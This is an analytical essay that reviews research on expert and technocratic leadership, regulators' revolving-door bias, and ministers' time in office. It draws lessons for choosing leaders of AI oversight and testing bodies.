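Jochimsen and Thomasius cite similar evidence from banking, a study of Germany's largest banks during the financial crisis that traced the poor results of state-owned banks to less competent supervisory boards. Board members' professional experience in business or finance mattered, but their education did not. Supervising a bank is closer to AI oversight than managing a state budget is, since a supervisory board also has to question people who know more about the business than it does. Central banking is a partial exception, because inflation has tended to be higher where more of the decision-makers were lawyers rather than economists.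 Even there, the evidence is stronger for professional experience than for education.

### Health ministers

Health ministries offer a more direct test of subject knowledge because some governments appoint doctors to run them and others don't. In *Do medical health ministers make different health system choices?*, Antonini, Costa-Font and colleagues (2026) applied a difference-in-differences design to 21 years of data from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

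Ministers who were doctors spent 11% to 14% more on prevention, such as vaccines, but did not increase total health spending. The effect on prevention held in both left- and right-leaning governments. It was weaker in coalition governments, probably because ministers who have to bargain with other parties have less freedom to move money around.

The amounts are small. According to *The single most important lesson from COVID-19*, OECD countries spent 2.8% of their health budgets on public health in 2017, so an increase of 11% to 14% would shift about 0.3% to 0.4% of health spending. But politicians tend to neglect prevention, because it costs money now and the people it protects may never know they would have fallen ill. Blinder's argument for giving experts the decisions whose benefits take years to appear would predict this result.

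Antonini and colleagues also found "some evidence" that overall mortality was lower under doctors. This is much less certain than the finding on prevention. Death rates depend on many things a health minister doesn't control, and they respond slowly to most kinds of prevention. Moving less than half of one percent of the budget would have to be very effective to noticeably change a country's death rate. A new government that cares about public health may also tend both to appoint a doctor and to buy more vaccines. In that case, difference-in-differences can't separate the minister's effect from the government's.

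When the health minister was a doctor, EU countries also had more physicians, and small countries had more nurses. That could mean better care, or it could mean that ministers favored their own profession. *Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?* gives some reason to suspect the second, since it found that hospital productivity in German states grew more slowly under physician ministers.

### Hospital heads in Chile

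The best evidence that the choice of leader matters comes from Chilean hospitals. In 2003 a scandal over illegal payments to senior officials led Chile's Congress to change how the state hired its top managers. Until then, superiors had picked most of these managers. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) describes the new system.

The civil service advertises each post, and applicants need a professional degree. An outside recruitment firm grades them against fixed criteria. A committee from the civil service and the ministry then interviews the best candidates and shortlists three, and the superior chooses one. The reform also raised the pay of public hospital heads by about 25%.

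Of 182 public hospitals, 88 adopted the system at different times between 2005 and 2019, which made it possible to measure its effects. Muñoz and Otero compared each of these with hospitals that had not yet adopted it, from 18 months before the change to three years after. Nobody had a full list of who had run which hospital, so they compiled one through several hundred freedom of information requests and matched it to records of about 16.5 million hospital stays.

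The government had started with larger hospitals, which had slightly higher death rates, so the two groups differed. But their death rates had moved in parallel before the reform, as difference-in-differences requires.

After the reform, deaths in hospital fell by an average of 8.1% over three years. For the adopting hospitals, which had been losing 2.58 of every 100 patients, that means a drop to about 2.37, or roughly two fewer deaths for every 1,000 admissions. The same improvement would save about 13 lives a year at a hospital of average size in the study, which discharged about 6,200 patients a year. The margin of error is wide, from about 3% to 13%, but it excludes zero.

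A hospital can also lower its death rate by admitting healthier patients or by sending the dying home. Chile's rules make this difficult, because patients in the public system can't choose their hospital and hospitals can't refuse them. Muñoz and Otero still checked for it. Deaths within 28 days of admission, wherever they happened, fell by 5.4%. Among emergency patients, whom a hospital has little chance to select, the death rate fell by 9%. Deaths at home, deaths in nearby hospitals and emergency readmissions within 30 days did not rise, and the patients' age, sex and illnesses did not predict any fall in deaths. To test whether any new head would have had the same effect, Muñoz and Otero also looked at changes of head before the reform, which had made no difference.

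### What the new heads were like

In 2004, 99% of the heads of Chile's public hospitals were doctors. No law required this, but many doctors thought the job should be theirs. One hospital head said in a civil service survey that an engineer would make a good adviser, but a doctor could always tell a head without medical training, "You don't understand this, you can't comment". By 2019, doctors made up only 53% of the heads of hospitals using the new system.

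The reform also raised the share of heads who had studied management by 36 percentage points, from 28%. Some were engineers, accountants or economists, and others were doctors with a postgraduate qualification in management. Muñoz and Otero estimated the reform's effect separately for each type of head.

| Head appointed under the new system | Change in hospital death rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
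| Doctor with management training | 9.6% lower | 3% to 16% lower |
| Non-doctor with management training | 8.5% lower | 2% to 15% lower |
| No management training | 2.9% lower | 7% lower to 1% higher |

Among hospital heads who had studied management, being a doctor made no detectable difference. Hospitals whose new heads had not studied management showed no clear improvement. The doctor who said in the survey that outsiders would not be able to stand up to medical staff seems to have been wrong, at least about outsiders who had studied management.

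Muñoz and Otero also tried to measure how good individual heads were. Some heads ran more than one hospital, which helped to separate their effect from the hospital's. Deaths fell by about 9% when a head from the better half arrived, and rose by about 15% when one from the weaker half did. These figures are partly circular, because the same deaths were used to rate the heads, but heads did not move in response to earlier trends in a hospital's death rate. On this measure, the reform brought in better heads.

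The reform does not seem to have worked by making people try harder. In 13 hospitals the same head was reappointed through the new system with the new pay, and deaths did not fall significantly. A further pay rise of about 15% in 2016, which went only to doctors, had no visible effect either. Performance pay was too weak to matter, since about 70% of scores were high enough to avoid any deduction, and even the worst performers would have lost only 7% of their pay. In terms of Alesina and Tabellini's model, the gain seems to have come from ability rather than effort. But the model assumes that officials and politicians are equally able on average, so it leaves out how the state chose people, which may have mattered most in Chile.

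The new heads may have done better partly by keeping their doctors. Fewer doctors left after the reform, although doctors' pay did not change. Based on conversations with managers and doctors, Muñoz and Otero think the heads may have offered other benefits, such as flexible schedules.

The study does not show whether management training makes people better managers or whether able people are more likely to study management. If the second is true, a government could still use the training to choose between candidates, but sending existing heads on a course might achieve nothing. Muñoz and Otero also could not separate the effect of open competition from that of higher pay. Paying the same person more did not help, but the higher salary may have attracted better applicants.

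### Why English hospitals showed so little

In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that changing the chief executive of a public hospital in England affected its performance, from the resources it used to how its patients fared. Yet chief executives earned different salaries, which suggests that employers thought some were better than others.

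Hospital size is one possible reason. According to the economists' summary on VoxEU, earlier research found that managers improved results in small organisations, such as schools, and in services with simple tasks. English hospitals have an average of 4,500 employees, and one person may not be able to change much in an organisation that large. Half of the hospitals in the Chilean study discharged about 600 patients or fewer in three months.

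Muñoz and Otero point to how English hospital chief executives were chosen. Reforms gave them more freedom and more reasons to meet targets, but local boards chose them without strict criteria. About a quarter had postgraduate training in management, close to the Chilean share before the reform. Incentives did little in either country, so this fits the idea that selection is what matters. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because Muñoz and Otero found large differences between individual Chilean heads, including many appointed under the old system, while Janke and colleagues found almost none between English ones.

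Evidence from private companies is also mixed. Muñoz and Otero cite a study in which chief executives with business degrees did not improve their firms' performance but did lower employees' wages. Public managers can't easily lower wages, because the state sets the pay scales, but the study is still a reason not to assume that a management degree guarantees better results.

AI oversight bodies are closer in size to the small organisations. Their heads can know everyone who works there, so the quality of the head should matter more than in a hospital with thousands of employees. But the bodies' tasks are not simple, so the comparison with schools holds only in part.

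### Better results or a different policy

Evidence on technocrats in economic ministries is harder to judge than evidence on hospitals, where fewer deaths are plainly a better result. Alexiadou's *Technocrats in Cabinets* used 25 years of data on ministers in European parliamentary democracies and found that technocrats cut welfare and liberalised labour markets more than party ministers did, especially during economic crises. They also did more of both than expert politicians, who had comparable knowledge, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Alexiadou thinks the ministers' career prospects help to explain it.

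If a prime minister wanted the cuts and party ministers kept putting them off, a technocrat who carried them out was more effective. But the technocrats may have wanted the cuts themselves. Alexiadou's review of the research shows that most finance ministers who had never held elected office came from banking, finance or economics. She argues that since the 1980s these professions have tended to favour free markets, so a government that appoints one of their members gets those preferences along with the expertise.

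Technocrats are not always on the free-market side of a cabinet. The reforms of De Geus, the Dutch employment minister, looked liberal to the trade unions but were more moderate than what many ministers from the more right-wing VVD party supported. Experts in the same profession also disagree. Alexiadou describes research on economic policymakers in 16 Latin American countries, which distinguished orthodox economists, who prioritized stability, from heterodox ones, who cared more about growth. Left-wing governments tended to appoint orthodox economists in bad times, after which budgets tightened, and were more likely to choose heterodox ones in good times. Both groups were experts, so in choosing between them these governments were also choosing a policy.

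The crises make it hard to tell these explanations apart. Governments cut spending in a slump whoever is finance minister, and Alexiadou asks in her review whether the cuts reflect technocrats' own preferences or those of voters frightened by a financial crisis. Her earlier work with Gunaydin found that technocratic finance ministers cut social spending more even after allowing for crises. That makes it less likely that the slump alone explains the cuts, but it doesn't show whether technocrats or voters wanted them.

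The same difficulty would arise with AI. Almost everyone would agree that an institute did better work if its testers found a dangerous flaw that another institute's testers missed. But if one regulator delayed twice as many models as another, some people would call it careful and others would call it needlessly cautious. Counting the delays would show which policy each regulator had followed, but not which regulator was better at the job.

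### How senior officials see expert ministers

Ministers depend on civil servants to carry out their decisions, so civil servants' opinions of them matter. Batista (2023), in *Technocrat or partisan cabinet ministers*, studied these opinions among senior officials in Brazil with an endorsement experiment. In such experiments, researchers randomly vary the named backer of an otherwise identical statement or proposal, then compare how people rate it. People may answer more honestly this way than when asked directly about a minister.

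The officials rated ministers with policy experience well for designing and carrying out policies but not for dealing with the presidency or the legislature, as supporters of elected politicians would expect. Yet they rated party ministers badly on everything, including the political work that ought to be their strength. The low ratings remained when Batista accounted for the officials' own backgrounds.

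Brazil is probably an extreme case. Batista notes that patronage and corruption are widespread there, so an official may see a party minister as someone who has come to hand out jobs. The ratings are also opinions, and officials may prefer ministers who resemble them. An expert could please the ministry's staff and still fail to get a bill through the legislature. The experiment suggests that an expert head would start with the goodwill of the staff, which could help a good deal in an AI institute whose employees could earn more elsewhere.

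### Which kind of expertise an AI body needs

Overall, the studies suggest that experience in the field and management skill matter more than formal knowledge of a subject. Neither finance study found that ministers' degrees helped, and Chilean hospitals did not improve under heads with medical training unless those heads had also studied management. The main exception is the doctors who became health ministers and moved money towards prevention, perhaps because they understood its value.

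The exception may be due to differences between the jobs. A health minister sets priorities for a whole system, and knowing the subject can change what seems important. A hospital head has to recruit and keep staff and spend a budget well, and the job of directing an AI testing institute is closer to this. Chile's hospitals kept more of their doctors under the new heads. That may be the most useful finding for AI, since an institute can lose researchers to companies that pay several times as much.

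This would weaken the argument that only a leading scientist can run an AI body. Petropoulos and Reddel's worry about poorly qualified leaders resembles the Chilean doctors' doubts that anyone but a doctor could run a hospital. But a hospital head can leave clinical decisions to the doctors because medicine has established treatments, whereas AI testing has no such settled methods. When researchers disagree about whether a result shows a real danger, the director may have to decide who is right, and a director who doesn't understand the dispute could only guess.

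A scientist who has learned to manage would be the safest choice, and Chile's experience suggests that such people may be more common than expected. The reform raised the share of hospital heads who were doctors with postgraduate management training by about 15 percentage points, from 20%. The country's first postgraduate courses in health management opened at about the same time, and people who wanted the job seem to have trained for it once the state made clear what it was looking for. Governments could encourage scientists to do the same by advertising the top posts in AI bodies and asking for evidence of management experience.

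Good managers also need the means to do the job. The Chilean heads already controlled their hospitals' staff, equipment and budgets. Chris Fall was also an experienced manager, but he had far fewer resources at the American testing centre.

None of these studies includes an AI body, and it would be hard to repeat them for one. Muñoz and Otero had 182 hospitals with the same legal powers and could count deaths in each every three months. There are only a handful of AI testing institutes, and they differ in their powers and budgets as well as in their leaders. They also have no equivalent of the death rate, because the number of flaws testers find will rise if the institute improves, but also if it gets more money or companies release worse models.

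A better measure might be the number of dangerous flaws found only after a model had passed testing. Staff turnover and the share of results that other laboratories could reproduce would be easier to count. Researchers would need the institutes to publish their findings.

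## Whether leaders favour the sector they came from

People who have spent years in a field usually have friends there and often think it deserves more money. The OECD study of health ministers found that EU countries had more physicians while a doctor held the post, but it could not show whether favouritism was the reason. Germany's state governments keep records detailed enough to show where the extra doctors came from.

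### Doctors in charge of German hospitals

German states set most hospital policy. A state health minister decides the number of hospitals and beds, including private ones, and pays for buildings and equipment. Health insurers pay for treatment, at prices that state authorities have had to approve since 2005. Ministers cannot directly hire hospital staff.

In *Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?*, Pilny and Roesel looked up the careers of 178 ministers in 15 states, ten western ones from 1955 to 2017 and five eastern ones from 1993. Twelve were doctors, who held office for 51 of the 745 years in the sample, counting each state's years separately.

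Pilny and Roesel treated hospital care as a production process. The inputs were the hours doctors and nurses worked and the value of buildings and equipment, and the output was the number of patients treated. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain. If a state's inputs grow by 3% and its hospitals treat 1% more patients, productivity has fallen by about 2%. They also calculated a version that rises when a smaller share of hospital patients die.

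They then used difference-in-differences to estimate how yearly growth changed when a doctor became minister.

| Yearly growth in | Change under a physician minister (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by hospital doctors | +1.4 |
| Hours worked by nurses | +0.9 |
| Buildings and equipment | +2.2 |
| Patients treated | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Patients treated, adjusted for deaths | +0.2 (could be chance) |
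| Productivity | −1.7 |
| Productivity, adjusted for deaths | −1.6 |

Physician ministers were in office for about three years on average, so a state's hospitals would have been roughly 5% less productive by the end than under a minister who wasn't a physician. Before a doctor took over, productivity had grown at about the same rate as in other states. Growth slowed in the doctor's first full year and returned to its usual rate after the doctor left, but nothing suggests that hospitals made up the shortfall.

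Physician ministers seem to have favoured hospitals mainly through the budget. They did not increase the total number of beds or shift beds towards departments that need more staff. Changing a hospital plan takes long negotiations with insurers and hospital associations, while a minister can increase investment quickly. In 2017, for example, North Rhine-Westphalia spent €780 million on hospital investment instead of the planned €530 million.

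New buildings and equipment need people to run them. Doctors and nurses at the Charité hospital in Berlin went on strike that same year because a new operating facility had come without extra staff. Hospitals also needed money for salaries, and the prices insurers paid tended to rise under physician ministers. Some of the additional doctors had probably delayed retirement, since the number of retired or inactive doctors fell. The number of doctors outside hospitals, where ministers have little power, did not change.

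This explanation is weakest on investment. When Pilny and Roesel looked only at western states, hospital staff still worked more hours and productivity still slowed, but the increase in investment disappeared. That increase may therefore have depended on the rebuilding of eastern hospitals after reunification.

It also disappeared when the comparison covered only states where the government had won or lost its majority by a few seats. Chance largely decides who governs after such a close election, and so who becomes health minister. In the narrowest version of this test, productivity growth fell by six to eight points, but doctors' hours grew by an extra 10.6 points a year, an implausibly large figure that probably reflects how few physician ministers were left in the sample. Still, the productivity slowdown appeared in every version, and it remained when any one of the twelve physician ministers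 was left out.

Whether this was favouritism depends on whether the hospitals needed the money. Pilny and Roesel accept that other ministers may have underfunded the hospitals. But patients were not detectably more satisfied, and the results barely changed after the adjustment for deaths. Doctors did change jobs less often when productivity slowed, which suggests they were happier at work. These findings on satisfaction cover only five physician ministers.

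There is no evidence here that the ministers were corrupt or favoured a particular hospital. Slovakia's health minister Andrea Kalavská, a doctor, once said, "Even though I'm health minister, I'm a doctor first of all". A minister who thinks that way will probably believe that what helps doctors also helps the public.

### Checking a former employer's work

Like an AI testing body, part of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looks for faults in what companies produce. Its accountants check companies' financial statements for errors, and most of them used to work for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. Those firms audit most large American companies, so the accountants may have to check statements that their old firm has already approved.

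In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva used freedom of information requests to find out where more than 250 of these examiners had worked, then studied over 19,000 reviews. To see what examiners had missed, they looked at financial statements that companies later had to correct, since these definitely contained an error.

*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that teams without anyone from the company's audit firm caught the error 32% of the time. Teams with such a person caught it 16% to 19% of the time, depending on team size. That is 40% to 50% less often, but the researchers' earlier summary gave a difference of about 30%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

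The connected examiners asked fewer questions about the part of the accounts that contained the error, and the questions they did ask about it were less likely to lead the company to correct the accounts.

Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, points out that this happened even though the examiners had no financial stake in the outcome. She suspects it was unconscious. The examiners may also have trusted the auditors because they knew how carefully their old firm worked. Such trust is often reasonable, but in these cases the firm had missed something.

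The effect was strongest in the first three to five years after an examiner joined the SEC, then began to fade. It was also weaker for examiners who had held another job between the audit firm and the SEC, which suggests that distance from the old employer matters as well as time.

The SEC seems to keep new examiners away from their old firm's clients for one year. Their chance of reviewing such a company was 3% in that year and 25% in the second. With four big audit firms, 25% is about what one would expect if nobody were trying to avoid the conflict. The restriction ends while the bias is still near its strongest. The American Accounting Association bars people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years. Toynbee thinks a fixed limit might be hard for the SEC to apply because it has too few staff.

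One connected examiner was enough to lower a whole team's success rate, which also weakens the idea that an AI body can solve the problem by mixing people from different backgrounds. A mixed team may still need a rule about who reviews which company.

### Industry experience without a former employer

Experience in an industry can also make a regulator more active. Blann (2023), in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, found that most of the SEC's regional directors had no practical experience in finance, but those who did opened 62% more investigations. This is consistent with the study of examiners, because someone can be good at spotting misconduct in an industry and still be bad at seeing it at their former firm.

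Research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, has given conflicting answers. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, describe two older studies. In 1979 William Gormley found that commissioners who came from broadcasting were more likely to favour broadcasters in their decisions. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen also took into account where commissioners went after they left, and found that an industry background hardly explained how they voted.

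A study by Pawel Popiel, summarised by NewsLab, found that the commissioners' party and their movement between industry and government both affected the topics they raised in public. A commissioner's past could therefore influence what the commission discusses even if it has little effect on votes.

Commissioners' careers are also hard to separate from their politics. *Who's controlling our energy future?* (Heern, 2023) covers the backgrounds of all 818 people who sat on American state utility commissions between 2000 and 2020. Among 23 commissioners in Montana, the one with the second most anti-environmental voting record had worked in oil and gas and later returned to it. The one with the most pro-environmental record had been a state legislator known for environmental laws. Both probably held these views before they joined the commission, so their careers may just reflect what they already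 believed.

### Officials who want a job in industry

The studies so far are mostly about where officials came from, but a regulator can also favour a company that might hire them later. Under the human-capital theory, officials instead enforce strictly to show how good they are, and the SEC's trial lawyers are the usual example.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 of these lawyers, who handled 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether a case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

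SEC lawyers who left for law firms collected more in damages, in cases that had any, but were otherwise no tougher than their colleagues. The differences were clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also each about 7% more likely. This is the pattern the theory predicts.

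Some outcomes were weaker, however, when the lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss an official's biggest favour to a company, which would be not to file one. The SEC does not publish the investigations it drops.

deHaan and colleagues looked in the other direction too, at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms. They found no systematic difference in how these lawyers' cases turned out, though the sample was small. Unlike the accountants, these lawyers were not checking their old firm's work.

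Agency heads have more influence than trial lawyers over how strict a regulator is. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traces the careers of people who headed 50 American agencies between 2000 and 2022. It gives the number of heads as about 500 in one place and 1,338 in another. About 69% had worked in the private sector before the appointment, and 64% went there afterwards.

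Agencies whose heads had moved between government and business took 53% more enforcement actions a year than other agencies, and their total penalties were almost six times as large. They also issued more new regulation, and their rules were 45% to 60% more likely to have above-average complexity. In a later version of the work, *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) concluded that this pattern challenges the idea that the revolving door makes regulators passive.

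The result offers only limited reassurance. "Private sector" here means any company, so the former head of a supermarket chain would count even at an agency that regulates aviation. A few very large fines could account for much of the difference in penalties. An agency can also be strict on average while its head protects one company.

Studies of individual companies find more favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann, cited by Emery and Faccio, found that American patent examiners were more likely to get a job at a company if they had granted it more patents. Duchin and Wang add that other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that some should not have been granted.

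Elisabeth Kempf studied 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's and found that investment banks generally preferred to hire those whose ratings had been accurate. But an analyst who had been generous to a particular bank was also more likely to get a job there.

### How long cooling-off periods need to be

The SEC study suggests that a restriction on handling a former employer's work should last three to five years. There is less evidence on how long officials should have to wait before joining a company they regulated.

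Emery and Faccio studied the careers of 420,153 senior people at 12,869 companies. When a company hired a former official within two years of the official leaving an agency, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74% to 87%. Companies that hired officials later had no detectable gain. This is only weak evidence that a two-year ban would be long enough, because the typical late hire had been out of government for 14 years, and officials' contacts may have stayed useful for three years or for ten.

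Companies that hired former officials were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts afterwards, and the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, where there should have been less to renegotiate. The pattern is some evidence against the harmless explanation that companies hire former officials because they understand how government buys things.

Restrictions on later jobs also seem to affect how officials behave in office. Duchin and Wang cite a study by Kalmenovitz and others in which SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions after the rules on their next jobs became stricter. Emery and Faccio cite a study by Tenekedjieva, who found that American insurance commissioners supervised companies more strictly in states that limited their moves into the industry. If officials were strict mainly to impress future employers, these rules should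 have made them more lenient.

According to research that Heern reviews, laws against the revolving door reduce the number of utility commissioners who go to work for the companies they regulated, but they also lower commissioners' expertise and shorten their time in office.

### Businesspeople in office

Politicians can favour their old industry as well. In *Executives in Politics*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang studied company executives who ran for federal office in the United States. When one won, the company's shares rose 1.4% more than expected within three days, a gain of about $200 million for the average company in the study. Shares in other companies in the same industry rose too.

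This shows what investors expected, and they can be wrong, but voting records are consistent with those expectations. Former executives in Congress were more likely than other politicians to support laws that business groups wanted and to oppose laws that trade unions wanted, even after the researchers allowed for party. This was also true of those who had won narrowly, so it cannot just reflect more pro-business voters. The researchers think these politicians may sincerely be more receptive to the needs of industries they know.

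Gains can be much larger where institutions are weaker. Szakonyi (2018), in *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, studied 2,706 Russian companies whose directors stood for regional parliaments. He compared narrow winners with narrow losers, who should have been similar in other ways. Over one term, a seat raised a company's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15%. The companies benefited from access to officials, and there was no sign that banks or investors trusted them more. When more businesspeople won seats in the same parliament, each company gained much less.

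In Britain, company executives can sit on government boards without being elected. Every major government department and agency has a board with part-time outside members, many of whom are current company executives. They are paid up to £20,000 a year to attend five to eight meetings. They must declare conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not disqualify them. The number of outside members on agency boards rose from 78 in 2010 to 200 in 2020.

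Andrews and Fahey (2025), in *Business executives' service on UK government boards and firm performance*, compared companies with and without an executive on a UK government board. They estimated that a company placing its first executive on a board could expect about £24 million more in yearly profit after tax and a tax bill about £9 million lower.

These figures are hard to take literally, since a handful of meetings is unlikely to be worth that much. Andrews and Fahey say their checks rule out success having led to the appointments. But in the same checks, companies with higher turnover and pre-tax profits were more likely to have an executive on a board. Governments probably invite people from companies that are already doing well.

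Favouring business can also be good policy. *The Economic Consequences of Businesspeople in Politics* (Potrafke, 2024) reviews research on politicians who had worked in business. These politicians tended to open markets, spend more on infrastructure and spend less on benefits. In American states, their policies increased economic growth. But people who relied on the benefits may not have been better off, and growth is a poor measure of how well somebody regulates a dangerous product.

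A company may also have less need to lobby when a former employee works in government. Lee and You make this argument in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking* about the office that negotiates American trade deals, where officials from industry already know what their old companies need. A company's influence could therefore grow while its recorded lobbying falls.

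### Which theory holds up

None of the three theories about officials' ambitions explains every case. The quid pro quo theory, in which officials go easy on future employers, fits the patent examiners best, but it also fits the insurance commissioners and part of the evidence on credit ratings. In all these cases, the official made decisions about a particular company that could later offer them a job.

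Evidence on SEC lawyers gives the human-capital theory good support, but only for those who joined firms that profit from strict enforcement. The evidence on agency heads is also consistent with the theory, but does not show why they were strict. The market-expansion theory, in which officials complicate the rules so that they can sell advice on them later, has the least support. Agency heads with business careers oversaw more complicated rules, but agencies that regulate more might write more complicated rules whoever leads them.

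The effect of leaders' career ambition depends mostly on who is hiring. In AI, the most likely employers are still the developers, so the main concern is the quid pro quo theory, that regulators favour companies that might later hire them.

Leaders who come from industry are probably influenced more by old loyalties or beliefs than by hopes of a new job. The best evidence, on SEC examiners and German health ministers, supports this in both cases. The shared-assumptions explanation is therefore strongest for leaders who come from an AI company.

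### A regulator from an AI laboratory

The SEC can, in principle, assign an examiner who came from Deloitte to clients of the other three big accounting firms. An AI testing body has fewer options, because it has few staff and a handful of companies build the models that matter most. A director who stepped back from every decision about a former employer would have to leave some of the most important decisions to a deputy.

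The director could still affect the old company by deciding about its rivals. A month's delay for one developer helps the others, so a former employee of one AI company has a conflict of interest in almost every case. The South Korean ministry chose to keep the team from LG, Bae's old employer, but a single decision can't show whether the minister's past played any part, and there are too few similar decisions to look for a pattern.

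Szakonyi's finding that businesspeople gained less when more of them won seats suggests one partial remedy. A government could hire from several competing companies, so that they would notice if one of them was getting special treatment. That would not help when all the companies want the same thing, such as voluntary instead of compulsory testing.

Owning shares makes the conflict worse, though none of these studies measured its effect. A former employee with 0.01% of an AI company worth $900 billion would own $90 million in shares. A decision that moved the company's value by 1% would be worth $900,000 to them, more than four years' pay at the top of the general federal scale. Making officials sell their shares, as Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic, removes that incentive. But the SEC examiners missed errors even though they had no financial interest, so selling the shares would not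 remove the rest of the bias.

Most jobs in AI oversight are too short for leaders' bias towards their former sector to fade. Someone on a two-year tour of duty would serve entirely within the period when SEC examiners were most biased. A government could limit hiring to people who left the industry at least five years ago, but their knowledge of frontier models would be badly out of date.

Favouritism towards a whole sector is the hardest kind to prevent, because cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules concern particular employers. Snabe, the European Commission's adviser, could step back from two companies, but his job was to advise on industry as a whole. German health ministers who were doctors could have followed every such rule and still increased hospital budgets. In AI, the equivalent might be more public money for computing power, or tests that companies find convenient.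 A minister could defend each of these decisions on its merits.

Which group a leader feels part of also matters. The German ministers had been doctors, and doctors benefited. A former safety researcher might feel more loyalty to other safety researchers than to their former employer, and might spend too much on the kind of testing they used to do. That would be a smaller problem than leniency, and some people would see it as correcting past neglect, as some see the money for German hospitals.

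AI testing bodies could at least check themselves for the kind of bias that Kubic and his colleagues found. Whenever someone discovers a serious flaw in a model that has passed testing, the body could record whether any of its testers had worked for the model's developer. Collecting enough cases would take years, so the body would need to start now.

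## How long nonpartisan leaders last

An AI oversight body would need several years to track its own bias, ideally under the same head. Unelected leaders have a reputation for leaving early. They have no party to protect them, and governments often appoint them to deal with temporary emergencies. If the reputation is deserved, it counts against putting nonpartisan experts in charge of testing AI.

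### Measuring time in office

Averaging the length of ministers' careers gives misleading results, because some ministers are still in the job when researchers collect their data. Leaving these ministers out would remove some of the longest careers, and treating their careers as finished would understate their length.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this problem. For each period, it measures the share of people still in office at the start who leave before the end. If 10 of 100 ministers leave in the first month and 9 of the remaining 90 leave in the second, the risk is 10% in both months and 81% of the ministers remain. People still in office when the data end are counted up to that point.

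A hazard ratio compares two groups by dividing one group's risk of leaving at any given moment by the other's. A ratio of 2 means the first group's risk is twice the second's, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is half.

### Technocrats in Europe

Vittori and colleagues applied this method to the ministers in their European dataset. Half of the technocrats had left after about 12 months, and half of the party ministers after about 17.

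These figures also give a rough idea of how many ministers last long enough to finish something. Suppose that a minister's risk of leaving is the same every month. If half of the technocrats leave in the first 12 months, half of the rest will leave in the next 12, so 25% will last two years. More generally, if half of a group leaves within m months, the chance of lasting t months is

0.5^(t/m)

For party ministers, 0.5^(24/17) is about 38%. The monthly risk of leaving is about 5.6% for technocrats and 4% for party ministers.

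The assumption of a constant risk is crude because elections and broken coalitions remove many ministers on the same day, and reshuffles often come at particular times. The formula also implies that the gap between the two groups should peak at 13 percentage points after about 20 months and then shrink. In the data, the gap kept growing between 20 and 30 months, so the formula is especially unreliable for longer stays.

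Its biggest fault is that it treats all technocrats alike. In cabinets led by a party politician, technocrats and party ministers lasted almost equally long. The gap came from technocrat-led cabinets and caretaker governments, which run a country until an election or until the parties form a new government. At any given moment, ministers in caretaker governments were 7.7 times as likely to leave as ministers in coalitions, and those in technocratic governments were three times as likely. Most caretaker governments with an unelected prime minister lasted four months or less. The five governments the dataset classes as technocratic, including Monti's, lasted six to 17 months.

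In a statistical model that held the type of cabinet constant, party ministers were 23% more likely to leave than technocrats. The survival curves for party-led cabinets show almost no difference, so this is weak evidence that technocrats last longer. But it suggests that technocrats leave early because their governments end, rather than because prime ministers tire of them.

Ministers often serve in more than one cabinet. Bright, Doring and Little, in *How do European democracies compare*, found that ministers in seven countries from 1945 to 2011 spent an average of 3.6 years in government in total, with country averages ranging from 1.8 years in Finland to almost six in Luxembourg. Huber and Martinez-Gallardo (2008), in *Replacing Cabinet Ministers*, studied 19 parliamentary democracies. In all of them except Ireland, more party ministers kept their posts when a government ended than left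 the cabinet. The study did not include nonpartisan ministers, who seem less likely to get a second term. In Portugal, independents made up 19% of ministers but only 12% of those who had been ministers before.

### What protects a nonpartisan minister

Some nonpartisans outlast the person who appointed them. Semenova (2020), in *Expert Ministers in New Democracies*, studied 11 countries in Central and Eastern Europe from the early 1990s to 2012. Technocrats' risk of leaving was 39% lower when a new prime minister took over than when the old one stayed. A new prime minister made almost no difference to the risk for ministers with political experience. New prime ministers may see technocrats as useful experts but politicians as allies of the previous leader. Semenova adds that technocrats keep this protection only while they stay out of party politics.

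The comparison is between technocrats in different situations, so it does not show that they outlast politicians overall. The region may also be unusual, because governments there chose ministers largely for their professional knowledge in the last decades of communism, and voters may still expect this. Semenova counts anyone with expertise who had never sat in parliament or held a leading party post as a technocrat, so some of these technocrats may have been ordinary party members.

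In presidential systems, ministers tend to last longer when the president is popular. Camerlo and Pérez-Liñán, in *The Politics of Minister Retention in Presidential Systems*, followed 159 Argentine ministers between 1983 and 2011, 94 of whom left in the middle of a president's term. Each additional percentage point of public approval for the president cut a minister's risk of leaving by about 2%.

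The study scored each minister from 0 to 1 for expertise and for political ties, instead of sorting ministers into fixed types. A minister's technocrat score was the lower of their expertise score and 1 minus their political ties score. Someone with a relevant doctorate who merely sympathised with a party scored 1 for expertise and 0.25 for ties, which gave a technocrat score of 0.75.

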